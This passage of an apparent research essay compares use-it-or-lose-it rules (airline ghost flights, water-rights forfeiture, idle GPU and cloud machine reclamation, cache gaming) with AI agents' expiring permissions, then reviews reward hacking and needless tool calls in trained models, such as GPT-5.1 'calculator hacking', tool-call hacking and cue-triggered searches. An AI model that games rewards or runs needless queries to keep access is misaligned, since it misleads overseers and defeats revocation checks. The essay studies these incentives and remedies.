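The two statements are compatible. A plane with 40 passengers isn't empty, but Lufthansa might still have cancelled the flight and moved everyone to a later one if its slot had been safe. The flight would then be a retention use for the airline and an ordinary service for its passengers. The definition of needless use was easy to apply to the payroll query, but it will be harder to apply to the many real cases that resemble this flight.

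Everybody who commented on the 18,000 flights had something to gain. Lufthansa wanted a more generous exemption, so it had a reason to emphasise how many flights the rule was causing. Ryanair accused it of "crying crocodile tears about the environment" while protecting its slots from competitors. But Hetzner (2022) observes in *Airlines square off with the EU and one another* that Ryanair was expanding and wanted slots itself. Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, proposed that Lufthansa sell the seats cheaply, which would have made the flights more useful but left Lufthansa with its slots. The head of Wizz Air, another low-cost airline, argued more directly that any company unable to operate its slots should make them available to rivals.

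The European Commission doubted that the rule was to blame. Its officials told Hetzner that Spohr was using ghost flights to excuse Lufthansa's competitive problems, and air traffic in the first six days of January had reached 77% of its 2019 level. They also pointed out that airlines could apply for an exemption where governments had restricted travel. Lufthansa replied that the exemption was slow and bureaucratic because it required approval at both airports. If so, flying a poorly booked plane may have been easier than applying, just as running a query can be easier for an AI agent than asking for a re-grant.

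Greenpeace used Lufthansa's figure of 18,000 flights to estimate the total for Europe. Lufthansa had about 17% of the European market, so if other airlines behaved in proportion, there would be slightly more than 100,000 ghost flights that winter (18,000 ÷ 0.17 is about 106,000). This forecast is based on one company's complaint and probably overstates the total. It counts poorly booked flights as empty or nearly empty, and it assumes that low-cost airlines have as much reason to protect slots as Lufthansa, even though many of them use smaller airports where slots are plentiful.

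Barrell later gave a much lower number in *The scandal of 'ghost flights'*, writing that more than 10,000 ghost flights flew over Europe that winter "according to recent analysis from Greenpeace". The 10,000 is more likely to be a misprint than a new count made after the event. The article says that Greenpeace extrapolated the figure from Lufthansa's data, and it repeats Greenpeace's earlier comparison with the yearly emissions of 1.4 million cars, which goes with the 100,000 estimate. The lower figure therefore can't be used to judge how accurate the forecast was.

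Between March 2020 and September 2021, 14,472 international flights left UK airports with no more than 10% of their seats filled, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *More than 1,500 'ghost flights' left Mancester airport during covid-19 pandemic*. The use-it-or-lose-it rule was not in force for nearly all of that time, so it can't have caused most of them. City AM's *More than 14,000 ghost flights departed from UK airports during Covid* reports that the total includes cargo flights and flights that brought British people home from abroad. Airlines may also have had a financial reason to fly. Barrell notes that an airline owes passengers a refund or another flight if it cancels, but may owe them nothing if the plane leaves without them.

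The count works out at about 760 flights a month. The rule returned at 50% for the following winter, and about 500 nearly empty flights left the UK each month from October to December 2021, according to *Airlines are wasting fuel on 500 'ghost flights' in the UK* (Mellor, 2022). Mellor states that airlines flew these planes to keep their slots. The figures don't support such a confident claim, since there had been more such flights per month without the rule. The rule may still have contributed, because demand for travel was recovering, which should have reduced the number of nearly empty planes whatever the airlines' motives.

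British Airways and Virgin Atlantic denied flying planes to retain slots. In January 2022 the aviation minister said the government had no reliable data on the number of such flights, according to Parallel Parliament. In March the government said it was not aware of any flown solely to retain slots. The word "solely" makes that statement easy to defend, since almost any flight carries a passenger or some cargo.

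The British government still treats the incentive as real. In 2026, after conflict in the Middle East closed airspace and reduced demand, it proposed letting airlines hand back some of their summer and winter slots without losing their rights to them. One reason, according to a document published by the UK Parliament, was the risk that airlines would fly empty or nearly empty planes to keep those rights.

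### Water rights, hoarding and waste

People disagree about airport slots because protecting airlines from the rule also protects them from competitors. Water law in the western United States involves the same conflict, and there is some enforcement data and a model of the trade-off.

Most of these states follow the doctrine of prior appropriation, under which the first person to claim water and put it to use has priority over later claimants in a drought. The right lasts only as long as its holder keeps putting the water to "beneficial use", which includes irrigation, household supply and industry. According to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Water Right Relinquishment* (2025), a holder can lose all or part of a right through extended periods of voluntary non-use, and the unused water returns to the state. In Washington, the period is five years. The Revised Code of Washington's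 *"Sufficient cause" for nonuse defined* (2020) excuses people who didn't use their water because of drought, military service or legal proceedings, among other reasons.

Critics say the rule makes people waste water. National Law Review's *The Purposeful Tension Within the Doctrine of Beneficial Use* describes water-rights holders who became reluctant to conserve water for fear of losing the right to whatever they saved. Several legislatures have considered bills to abolish forfeiture, often for this reason. The complaint makes economic sense, but neither the article nor the bills show how much water anyone has wasted.

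The risk to holders of water rights depends on how often the rule is enforced. *Does the "Use it or lose it" doctrine have teeth?* (Yourek, Haller and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure enforcement in the United States, using Washington State's records. It covers rights whose holders had asked the state to approve a change, such as taking the water from a different place or irrigating more land. Such a request leads officials to check whether the holder has left any of the water unused for too long. About 10% of the changed rights lost some water through this process from 1967 to 1999, compared with 35% from 2001 to 2019.

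Yourek and colleagues attribute that increase mainly to the state, which hired more staff to process applications and reviewed them more strictly after several court cases and new statutes. The increase therefore doesn't mean that people were leaving more water unused. The amount lost in a typical forfeiture fell over the same period, partly because courts or review boards had already examined more of the rights.

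The 35% figure covers only people who asked for a change, so it isn't the risk that an ordinary farmer faces. People who never ask may escape scrutiny for decades. A farmer who has left some water unused might therefore respond to the rule by keeping quiet, without wasting any water. Yourek and colleagues note that nobody knows how far the risk of forfeiture discourages people from selling or leasing water, and they suggest further exemptions to make such changes safer. A company could create a similar problem with AI agents if it audited all of an agent's permissions whenever the agent's owner asked to change one. Owners who expected to lose something in the audit would stop asking, even when they wanted to give up a permission.

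The regional figures partly support the complaint about conservation. In eastern Washington, many of the changed rights were old and allowed more water than modern irrigation needs. Officials often approved these changes for a smaller amount, and 43% of changed rights in the region lost water. In the central region the figure was 30%, partly because courts had recently confirmed many of the rights there and holders had not had time to go five years without using them. So a farmer who installs better equipment can lose the right to the water it saves. The records don't show whether other farmers saw this happen and kept their old equipment.

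Abolishing forfeiture would create a different problem, according to an economic model in Yoder (2024), in *Use it or Lose it*. Farmers arrive in a river basin one after another, and each invests in ditches to claim some water. Any part of a claim that a farmer doesn't use has some probability of forfeiture. Since older claims take priority in a drought, a late arrival might prefer to buy an old right than to file a new claim, and would pay up to

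value of the water × (chance of losing it in a drought under a new claim − chance under the old right)

If the water is worth $100,000 a year, and drought would cut off a new claim in 40% of years but an old right in only 10%, a newcomer would pay up to $30,000 a year for the old right. This price rises as more users claim water from the basin, because new claims become less secure.

Without forfeiture, early settlers can profit by claiming more water than they will ever use and waiting to sell it. They also dig ditches that they need only to establish the claim. Stricter enforcement makes this speculation less attractive, but for a claim of a given size, a higher risk of forfeiture leads farmers to pour more unnecessary water on their crops to protect it. Changing the strictness of the rule therefore mostly trades off hoarding against waste.

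The best compromise changes over time. Forfeiture does the most good early on, when speculators can still claim plenty of water. Once nearly all the water in the basin has been claimed, new claims are too insecure for anyone to profit from making extra ones, so the rule has little speculation left to prevent but can still cause waste. Yoder points out that this matches the history, since western states all adopted forfeiture when they were thinly settled and have recently been adding exceptions. But the model is still a work in progress, and growing concern about conservation could explain the exceptions equally well.

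### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The airlines, officials and farmers in these cases knew the rule, expected to be around for years and valued what they stood to lose. An AI agent may have no such knowledge, memory or motive, but the engineers who run it usually do. These cases are therefore better evidence that people will make agents run needless queries than that agents will decide to run them. The scripts that computer users write to keep idle machines from being reclaimed are a closer parallel to this behaviour.

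In other respects, a retention use is easier for an agent than for an airline. Under the relaxed rule, Lufthansa still had to operate half of its slots. Each flight needed a crew and fuel, and passengers and journalists could see the empty seats. An agent under a typical access rule needs to make only one query every 90 days. If airlines were willing to lose money on flights to protect their slots, a minute of computing is unlikely to deter anyone who has a reason to keep a permission. Because it takes so few resources, a retention use by an agent also does less direct damage, unless the permission covers something like sending payments.

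The trade-off between hoarding and waste is also different for agents' permissions. Slots and water are scarce, so holding them keeps others out, and the holder may be able to sell them later for a profit. Ten agents can all have read access to the same database, and none of them can sell it. A company that stopped revoking unused permissions wouldn't have to worry about speculators, but it would leave attackers more permissions to exploit. It would also lack the check in Yoder's model, where a farmer must spend money on ditches to make a large claim. Developers can often request broad permissions at the start at almost no expense, so the threat of later revocation does little to make them ask for less.

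In Yoder's model, a stricter rule means a higher chance that farmers lose whatever they don't use. Replacing human review with automatic removal would likewise raise an agent's chance of losing unused access, and would make retention uses more attractive. A company can also make its rule stricter by shortening the idle window, which has no equivalent in the model. This lowers the break-even cost, as the earlier calculation showed, but an agent or engineer who still finds the query worthwhile has to run it more often, for example every 30 days instead of every 90.

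## Idle machines and shared caches: what computer users do under the rule

Some computing systems measure how much people use a resource and automatically take it back when they use it too little. These systems are the closest existing match to software that removes an AI agent's unused permissions. Their users are people, so their behavior is weak evidence of what an agent would choose. But users have already written programs that use a resource on a schedule just to keep it, and anyone can give such a program to an agent.

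### Busy loops and fake workloads

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) presents a way to share a data centre's processors and memory that gives users no reason to overstate their needs. To show that users do cheat, the paper describes a search company that gave people dedicated machines if they could keep them busy, for example at 80% of capacity. Users raised their usage with busy loops, which are code that repeats a pointless step.

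Suppose a team's real work uses 50% of its machine, and the team runs a busy loop to add the 30 points it needs to keep the machine. The team would have kept the machine without the rule, but now the company pays for more electricity and has usage records that wrongly suggest the team needs most of the machine's capacity.

The story takes up two lines of a conference slide, which doesn't name the company or say how many users did this. A fuller account comes from the University of Florida, whose HiPerGator supercomputer has many GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. According to UFIT Research Computing's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance*, software ends any job that leaves a GPU completely unused for an hour, even if the job's other GPUs are busy.

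The policy shortened queues and got more work done, presumably because many users gave up GPUs they weren't using. Some users ran fake workloads to get around it, though UFIT Research Computing doesn't say how common this was. The university now suspends offenders' accounts for two weeks and makes their sponsors acknowledge the violation. Students who do it again face a referral to the conduct office, and users from outside the university face a permanent ban.

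People sometimes have good reason to leave a GPU idle. A researcher might use one to generate answers from a language model, then spend two hours scoring the answers on ordinary processors before returning to the GPU. Under the Florida rule, the job ends halfway through the scoring. The university recommends splitting such work into a chain of separate jobs. That takes some reorganising and may mean another wait in the queue, both of which the researcher can avoid by running a fake workload on the GPU.

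KeepGPU's *Keep GPU* describes a free program for people in this position. It occupies some of the GPU's memory and does small calculations at intervals, so that the scheduling software counts the GPU as active. Its developers argue that losing a reservation can be far worse than running a tiny loop. This is the break-even condition for a retention use, where L is the wait for another GPU and c is the loop. They also present the program as polite because it backs off when the GPU is busy with real work, but it still keeps the next person in the queue waiting.

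### Oracle's free machines

Oracle, a software and cloud company, lets anyone run a few small virtual machines on its computers free of charge. In January 2023 it began emailing users whose free machines had been idle for seven days, warning that it would stop the machines in a week. Oracle's *Always Free Resources* states that the company may reclaim a machine if all of these are true over a seven-day period:

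- The 95th percentile of processor use is below 20%.
- Network use is below 20%.
- Memory use is below 20% (this applies only to the larger type of free machine).

The 95th percentile is the level that processor use stays below 95% of the time. The other 5% of a 168-hour week is 8.4 hours, so a machine passes the processor test if it runs at 20% or more for a little over 8.4 hours a week, or about 72 minutes a day, even if it does nothing the rest of the time. Passing this test is enough to keep the machine from being counted as idle, because an idle machine must fail every applicable test.

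Faking this activity takes more than the single query that renews a typical permission, but it is still easy, and Oracle pays for the electricity. Within weeks of the emails, people were sharing programs that use processor time at intervals, occupy memory or run network speed tests. One recipe had the machine calculate pi to about a hundred million decimal places and discard the result.

The threshold was 10% at the start of 2023. Oracle raised it to 15% in April and to 20% later that year, and it was still 20% in June 2026, according to documentation quoted in *Oracle Cloud halving always free resources on the 15th June*. No evidence shows that Oracle raised the threshold in response to the scripts, and demand for free machines would explain the increases just as well.

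Raising the threshold does little to catch users who fake activity with a script, because they only have to change one number. It does more harm to honest users whose machines have little to do. A small website that keeps its processor at 12% was safe in March 2023 but at risk by May, though the site had not changed. Its owner can either lose the machine or start faking activity, so a stricter rule can lead people who were really using their machines to game it.

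Measurement errors may have the same effect. In *OCI has reclaimed idle (NOT!) Always Free compute resources*, a post on Oracle's forum, a customer complained that the company had stopped machines while the customer was working on them, even though their processor use was above the 10% limit. This is one person's account, and the customer may have misread the percentile. But a user who doesn't trust the measurement has reason to add load as a safety margin.

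The burden of a re-grant, L in the break-even formula, varied a great deal. A user could restart a stopped machine if the region had capacity. Oracle warns that users may get an "out of host capacity" error when creating a machine, and advises them to wait or try another location. Some users spent days trying to create one. Users who expected such a delay would have found even a wasteful script worthwhile.

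Users could also keep their idle machines honestly by switching to a pay-as-you-go account. Oracle told them that it would not stop machines on those accounts, and that they would not be charged if they stayed within the free limits. Some people couldn't switch because Oracle rejected their cards, and others may not have wanted to risk a bill. An exemption like this reduces needless use only among people who can get it and trust it.

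L can also rise after someone already has the resource. In June 2026 Oracle halved the free allowance for its larger machines, from four processors and 24 gigabytes of memory to two and 12, without announcing it. InfoQ's *Oracle Quietly Halves Free Tier Ampere A1 Compute Limits* (2026) quotes a warning that a user who loses a machine above the new limit may be unable to create another like it. The loss could then be permanent, which in the break-even model makes a retention use much more attractive. The change probably produced few fake workloads, because the users who reportedly kept their larger machines had pay-as-you-go accounts, which the 2023 emails exempted from the idle rule. For agents, the equivalent would be a company that tightened its policy on new permissions but left existing ones alone, which would give agents a reason to protect every permission they already had.

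### Keeping a file in fast memory

A cache is a small amount of fast memory that holds copies of files so a computer doesn't have to fetch them from a slower disk. A full cache must drop a file to make room for another. Many caches drop the file that has gone longest without a request, so how long a file can sit idle depends on how busy other users are. Others drop the file with the fewest requests. Under either rule, a user can keep a file in the cache by requesting it when they don't need it.

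Suppose a cache has room for two files and keeps whichever ones get the most requests. Anna and Ben each use two files of their own, requesting one six times an hour and the other four times. The cache holds each person's more requested file, so it can serve 60% of their requests quickly. Then Anna writes a script that makes each of her requests twice. Her files now get 12 and eight requests an hour, while Ben's still get six and four. The cache drops Ben's file to hold both of Anna's, so all of her real requests are fast and none of his are.

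In *OpuS*, Yu, Wang and colleagues had two users share a cache that dropped the least recently requested data. After 200 requests, one user tripled its request rate by adding needless requests. More of its data stayed in fast memory, and the share of the other user's requests served from fast memory fell sharply. The researchers programmed the cheating, so the experiment shows that a user can gain by cheating, not how many people do it. Losing a place in the cache only makes reads slower, but a needless request takes so little effort that even this small penalty is worth avoiding.

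Giving each user a separate cache of equal size would stop Anna from pushing out Ben's files. But Friedman, Gkatzelis and colleagues point out that this can be very inefficient when users want similar files, because each cache holds its own copy. Keeping one shared copy of each file saves space but lets users cheat in another way.

In an example from Yu and colleagues, the cache again has room for two files and can hold part of a file. Anna and Ben each make 60% of their requests for the same price list. The rest of Anna's requests are for her notes, and the rest of Ben's are for his. If each had a separate cache with room for one file, both would store the price list, and 60% of their requests would be fast.

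Suppose instead that they pool the space. Each can choose how to fill one file's worth, and they split the space for any file that both want. The price list takes half of Anna's allowance and half of Ben's, and each uses the other half to store half of their own notes. Now 80% of each person's requests are fast, made up of the 60% that are for the price list and half of the 40% that are for notes.

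The software infers what people want from their requests, so Ben can mislead it. He requests his notes nine times an hour instead of four, while still requesting the price list six times. His notes now look like his favourite file, so the software uses his whole allowance on them. Anna has to use all of hers on the price list, which Ben can read too. All of Ben's real requests are fast, and Anna's share of fast requests is back to 60%.

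### Why no policy fixes this completely

Pu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *FairRide*, proved that no way of allocating a shared cache can have all of these properties:

- **A guaranteed share:** nobody does worse than with a separate cache of equal size.
- **Resistance to gaming:** nobody can gain at someone else's expense by misrepresenting what they want.
- **Full efficiency:** it is impossible to make one user better off without making another worse off.

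The example of Anna and Ben is enough to show why. If both are honest, an efficient policy must store the whole price list, because replacing any part of someone's notes with a missing part of the price list would help both of them. That leaves room for one more file, which must be split between their notes. So at least one of them, say Ben, has at most half of his notes stored, and at most 80% of his requests are fast.

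Now suppose Ben pretends to want only his notes. A separate cache would have held all of them, so the guarantee forces the policy to store them all. This leaves room for one file. Ben seems not to care which file that is, and Anna prefers the price list, so an efficient policy stores the price list. Ben now gets 100%, while Anna falls from at least 80% to 60%. Users can therefore game any policy that is efficient and guarantees a share.

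FairRide, the policy that Pu and colleagues propose, gives up a little efficiency by sometimes blocking people from reading a file in fast memory if they didn't contribute space for it. If n people contributed, it blocks everyone else with probability 1/(n + 1). When Ben inflates his requests, only Anna contributes space for the price list, so FairRide blocks him half the time he tries to read it. He gets 40% from his notes and 30% from the price list, for a total of 70%, compared with the 80% he would have got by being honest.

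This works for two people, but Yu and colleagues found a case with four in which FairRide can still be gamed. Each person controls half a file's worth of space:

- Anna wants only file 1.
- Ben makes 55% of his requests for file 2 and 45% for file 1.
- Cara and Dan each make 55% of their requests for file 2 and 45% for file 3.

If everyone is honest, Ben, Cara and Dan split the space for file 2. Ben uses the little space he has left to help Anna store file 1, and about 78% of his requests are fast. If he pretends to prefer file 1, he and Anna store all of it, and Cara and Dan have to use all their space for file 2. Because two people are now storing file 2, FairRide blocks Ben from it only a third of the time. His requests for file 1 (45% of his total) are all fast, as are two-thirds of his requests for file 2 (the other 55%), which brings him to about 82%. Cara and Dan fall from 70% to 55%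 because they have no space left for file 3.

Changing the blocking probability doesn't help, because Pu and colleagues had already shown that 1/(n + 1) was the only formula that could work, and it fails in the four-person case. Their impossibility theorem is unaffected, because its proof doesn't depend on FairRide.

OpuS, the replacement that Yu and colleagues propose, blocks some of each user's requests, and blocks more when that user's presence causes everyone else a greater loss. If any user would do better with a separate cache, OpuS splits the cache equally among all users. The table shows how Anna and Ben do under each policy when they share the price list.

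| Policy | Ben's fast requests if honest | Ben's if he inflates requests | Anna's if Ben inflates requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sharing | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| FairRide | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| OpuS | 64% | about 60% | about 60% |
| Separate caches | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Ben has no reason to cheat under OpuS, but being honest gets him 64% instead of 80%, even if he never considered cheating. This example makes OpuS look worse than it did in tests with more users and data, where its rate of fast requests was 16.6% better than FairRide's and within 7% of the best possible.

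The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to permissions because it depends on scarce space, and one agent's permission to read a database doesn't displace another's. But agents could still exploit the same inference that Ben does. When software estimates need from requests, it relies on evidence that the user produces, and the user can make an extra request with almost no effort.

### Ranking staff by AI use

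People may also inflate their usage when only their position in a ranking is at stake. AI companies measure use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. By spring 2026, technology executives were describing high token use as a sign of a good employee, and Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded it, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

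Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, describes companies that ranked staff on leaderboards and workers who competed to use the most tokens. When the bills arrived, the heaviest corporate users were spending $7,500 per employee per month. By June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting use, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard.

This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, but nobody has measured how much of the use was needless. Bills would have risen anyway, because agents call a model many times for one task. Constantin reports that such tools tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token fell sharply. Some of the loudest complaints about waste came from executives with something to sell. Alex Karp, who told CNBC that businesses were getting no value from their tokens, runs Palantir, a software company that sells AI products.

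The rankings differ from a use-it-or-lose-it rule because no one in these companies lost access for using too little AI. They are still relevant because the people who competed on them often run agents. An employee who wants a higher figure can give an agent more work, whether or not anyone needs the results. This can happen even if the agent has no information about the ranking and no incentive to improve it.

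### When the owner schedules the use

An agent's owner could arrange retention uses in the same way. Suppose a re-grant takes an engineer two hours of forms and reminders, and the agent needs a certain permission once every 1,000 days on average. With a 90-day idle window, the permission will usually have lapsed by the time the agent needs it, so the engineer can expect about one re-grant every three years, or 40 minutes of work a year. A weekly query that keeps the permission active might take five minutes to set up and no work after that. On average, it would save those five minutes in less than two months.

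In the model, a self-interested agent renews a permission only when doing so is worthwhile, but renewal by script is less selective. Once an engineer has written a script to renew an agent's access to the payroll database, adding the agent's other 49 permissions takes little extra effort, so the engineer has no reason to work out which of them the agent will need. The log then shows regular use of all 50, including those the agent will never need.

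The engineer also avoids most of the drawbacks, since the company pays for the computing and the security team probably takes the blame if an attacker exploits an old permission. But if the payroll report fails on day 92, people will ask the engineer why. Caps on AI spending don't change this much, because a weekly query uses few tokens and an ordinary script uses none.

Some scheduled queries are legitimate, such as checking that a password hasn't expired before an important job. An engineer who mainly wants the renewal can also call the query a test, and may partly believe that it is one.

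AI agents can already hold hardware for their users. KeepGPU provides an interface for agents, and ClawHub's *GPU Keepalive with KeepGPU* gives OpenClaw, an AI agent program, instructions for holding a GPU when its user asks. A GPU reservation isn't a permission to read data, and publishing the instructions doesn't show that anyone has followed them. But they do show that an agent can use a resource just to keep it without any ambition of its own, because its user wants to keep the resource and the agent does what the user asks.

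An agent following a schedule would run the payroll query every Monday even if it knew that its permission was safe, because it was instructed to. To find out what the query is for, the company would have to apply the test described earlier to the engineer instead, by guaranteeing that the permission is safe and checking whether the schedule is still there a month later.

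## How training can teach an agent to use tools it does not need

An engineer may deliberately schedule a needless weekly query to keep access, but training can also teach an agent to use tools needlessly without anyone intending it, if it rewards something that usually accompanies tool use. The evidence comes from agents whose access was never at risk, so it shows how such habits form, not that revocation rules produce them.

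### Rewards for activity

Reinforcement learning has a long record of agents that perform an activity without achieving its intended result. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a program that earned reward for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but received no penalty for riding away. The program rode in circles near the start, earning reward during the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

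*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there instead of racing. It crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, but scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

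These are cases of specification gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking when the exploited objective is a training reward or a test score. Tool calls are prone to it because developers want agents to look things up instead of guessing, and counting searches is easier than checking whether a search informed the answer.

OpenAI found an example in GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (Williams, Raymond and Carroll, 2025) reports that a training bug rewarded superficial use of web tools. GPT-5.1 learned to do sums with its browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. In OpenAI's comparison of four successive models, calculator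 hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour.

If GPT-5.1's browser permission had been set to expire after a period without use, each of these sums would have restarted that period, even though the model had searched for nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks the same behaviour under the label "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A reward for shallow web-tool use is enough to explain the behaviour without the motive this label implies.

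The habit also appeared in later models. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled real ChatGPT conversations and had another model grade the last reply in each. They found 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. The increase may be unrelated to the original bug.

Before looking at the GPT-5.4 results, Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 1.7, about a twentieth of the real one. Their forecast came from having GPT-5.4 write new replies to users' conversations with GPT-5.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test setup and the real product. Laboratory tests for retention uses could have the same problem, since a tool habit may be far more common in real use than in a simulation.

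Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with public chats from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the one in its actual deployment. The people in those chats were writing before GPT-5.1 existed, so the behaviour must come mostly from the model rather than its particular users. However, the public chats predicted tool-related behaviours in general much less accurately than they predicted ordinary chat failures.

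### When the reward counts tool calls

A reward that developers chose deliberately can have the same effect as a bug if it gives credit for useful calls and does not penalize useless ones. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer chemistry questions with tools such as database lookups and molecular weight calculators. Each question came with a reference list of the calls needed to answer it, 3.15 on average.

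One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the needed calls that the agent made. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model was making 18.33 calls per question. About half of those calls were to a tool it had already used. In 97% of its attempts, it used up its allowance of calls without answering.

That was a sensible response to the reward. An agent that isn't sure which calls it needs can only gain by trying more. The reward also didn't depend on the final answer, so giving one would have ended the agent's chance to match another item on the list.

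The remedy was to bring in precision, the share of the agent's calls that were needed. A standard measure called F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a question needs three calls. An agent that makes those three and 15 others has a recall of 100%, the same as an agent that makes only the three. The 15 extra calls reduce precision from 100% to 17% (3/18) and F1 from 100% to 29%. With F1 as the reward, the model made 3.06 calls per question, rarely repeated a tool and never ran out of calls before answering. But the penalty for extra calls also lowered recall for the right tools from 98% to 90%, because the model skipped some calls it needed.

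A use-it-or-lose-it rule partly resembles the recall reward, because it credits an agent for each permission it uses and does not penalize needless uses. Unlike an agent under such a rule, the chemistry agent got its credit at the end of the same question.

Designers who try to discourage extra tool calls can end up discouraging all of them. S1-VL is a model that answers scientific questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image before answering. ScienceOne AI's *S1-VL* (2026) reports that the developers first gave the full efficiency score for zero or one tool calls and a lower score for more. The model stopped using its tool altogether. A call earned no extra credit and subjected the model to a further check on whether it had cropped the right part of the image.

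The developers then changed the reward for correct answers to:

0.5 + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × efficiency + 0.1 × bonus

Consistency measures whether the reasoning and the cropped image support the answer. Efficiency is now 0 for no calls and 1 for one call, then falls gradually to 0 at eight calls, the maximum. The bonus is 1 if the model makes any call. The developers report that the model no longer gave up its tool.

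But this reward encourages needless tool use. If the model can answer a question correctly, with perfect consistency, from the original image alone, it earns 0.8 for making no calls, 1.0 for making one, and 0.9 for making all eight. ScienceOne AI tried to teach restraint at an earlier stage, with examples in which the model answered without manipulating the image because doing so would have revealed little. That may have limited needless cropping, but the final reward works against that restraint. Its bonus also resembles the rule in access systems that a single use of any kind is enough to keep a permission.

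Agents can also make tool calls and then ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that answer questions by consulting several sources. Developers usually reward such agents for correct answers and correctly formatted tool calls. Neither reward requires an agent to use the information it retrieves. Ma and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "tool-call hacking".

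Ma and colleagues retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. It then made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens and reads web pages. This alone is weak evidence of unnecessary tool use, since search might have been the most useful tool. In a more direct test, they replaced the text that a tool returned with the single word "content", and DeepResearcher often carried on as though it had found what it was looking for. The published example shows only a single step, but they say they saw the same pattern consistently.

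Their alternative reward requires the agent to state whether each result was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. During training, they sometimes replace a cited passage with text on another topic and measure how much the agent's judgement changes. If the agent's estimate of the chance that the result was helpful falls from 90% to 30% after the swap, it earns 0.6. If the estimate doesn't change, the agent earns nothing for that part of the reward, because it evidently wasn't relying on the passage.

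The agent trained this way spread its calls more evenly across tools. On one set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, a grading model accepted 78.0% of its answers, compared with 67.4% for the retrained DeepResearcher. But an agent that answers without consulting any source gets no credit for citations or supporting evidence. The reward may therefore still favour a needless search on a question the agent could have answered from memory, as long as the agent reads the results.

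### Tool calls triggered by an irrelevant cue

The agents described so far overused or neglected their tools in general. An agent could also learn to make needless calls only in certain circumstances, which would be harder to notice. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could learn to call a tool in response to an irrelevant feature of a question.

Researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model two tools, web search and a program that runs Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful. In each experiment, they added a cue to every question of one kind. One cue was a tag that looked like a label from a web index. The tag had no bearing on whether a question required a search, but during training it appeared only on questions where searching helped.

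They then gave the agent maths problems in two versions, with and without the cue, and measured:

rise = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

On a set of grade-school problems, the web index tag raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. When the model had been trained without cues, adding one at test time changed the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

| Cue on the factual training questions | Rise on hard maths | Rise on grade-school maths |
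|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| "Reference" tag | 7.7 | 20.1 |

Many of these searches did no visible harm. Accuracy on the grade-school problems was 83.0% with the web index tag and 84.4% without it. A developer who checked only the answers could easily miss the searches, which affected two problems in five. The instruction about answer tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% without it to 81.6% with it.

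The cue could increase searching even when it was not perfectly reliable. Yang and colleagues varied how often the answer-tag instruction accompanied questions that called for search. At 80%, the instruction still raised searches on hard maths by 11.7 points, but at 70% the effect vanished. They tested this threshold with only one cue, so it may differ for others.

The reverse experiment mostly failed. Yang and colleagues added cues that looked like computer code to the maths problems, but the agent still ran little needless Python on factual questions. They attribute the difference to skill. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths barely changed. On this account, an agent can learn to associate a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well.

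The researchers also swapped the cues to test whether the code cues were simply weaker. Search-like cues on the maths problems still led to no needless use of Python, which fits the explanation based on skill. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, so the match between cue and tool also matters.

The finding about skill is less certain than the main result. The experiment compared only one tool that the agent learned to use well with one that it didn't, and the two tools, search and Python, differ in many other ways. For example, the model could already solve about 90% of the grade-school problems before this training, so it may have had little reason to depend on Python. Yang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. But if they are right, better agents will be more prone to this kind of needless tool use.

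Their remedy was to judge each call separately. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, saw the question, the tool and what the agent had typed into it, and decided whether the call was necessary. A call counted as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without the tool. The agent earned:

1 for a correct answer (otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A single needless search therefore halved the reward for a correct answer. Necessary calls earned no extra reward, which avoids the problem with S1-VL's bonus. With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the maths problems, with or without a cue, and its accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

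A necessity reward would penalise the finance agent's day-89 query if its task that day was to summarise invoices. It wouldn't penalise a query that an engineer had written into the agent's instructions, because the task would then require the query. The reward might also discourage useful caution, since Yang and colleagues told the judge to treat double-checking as unnecessary.

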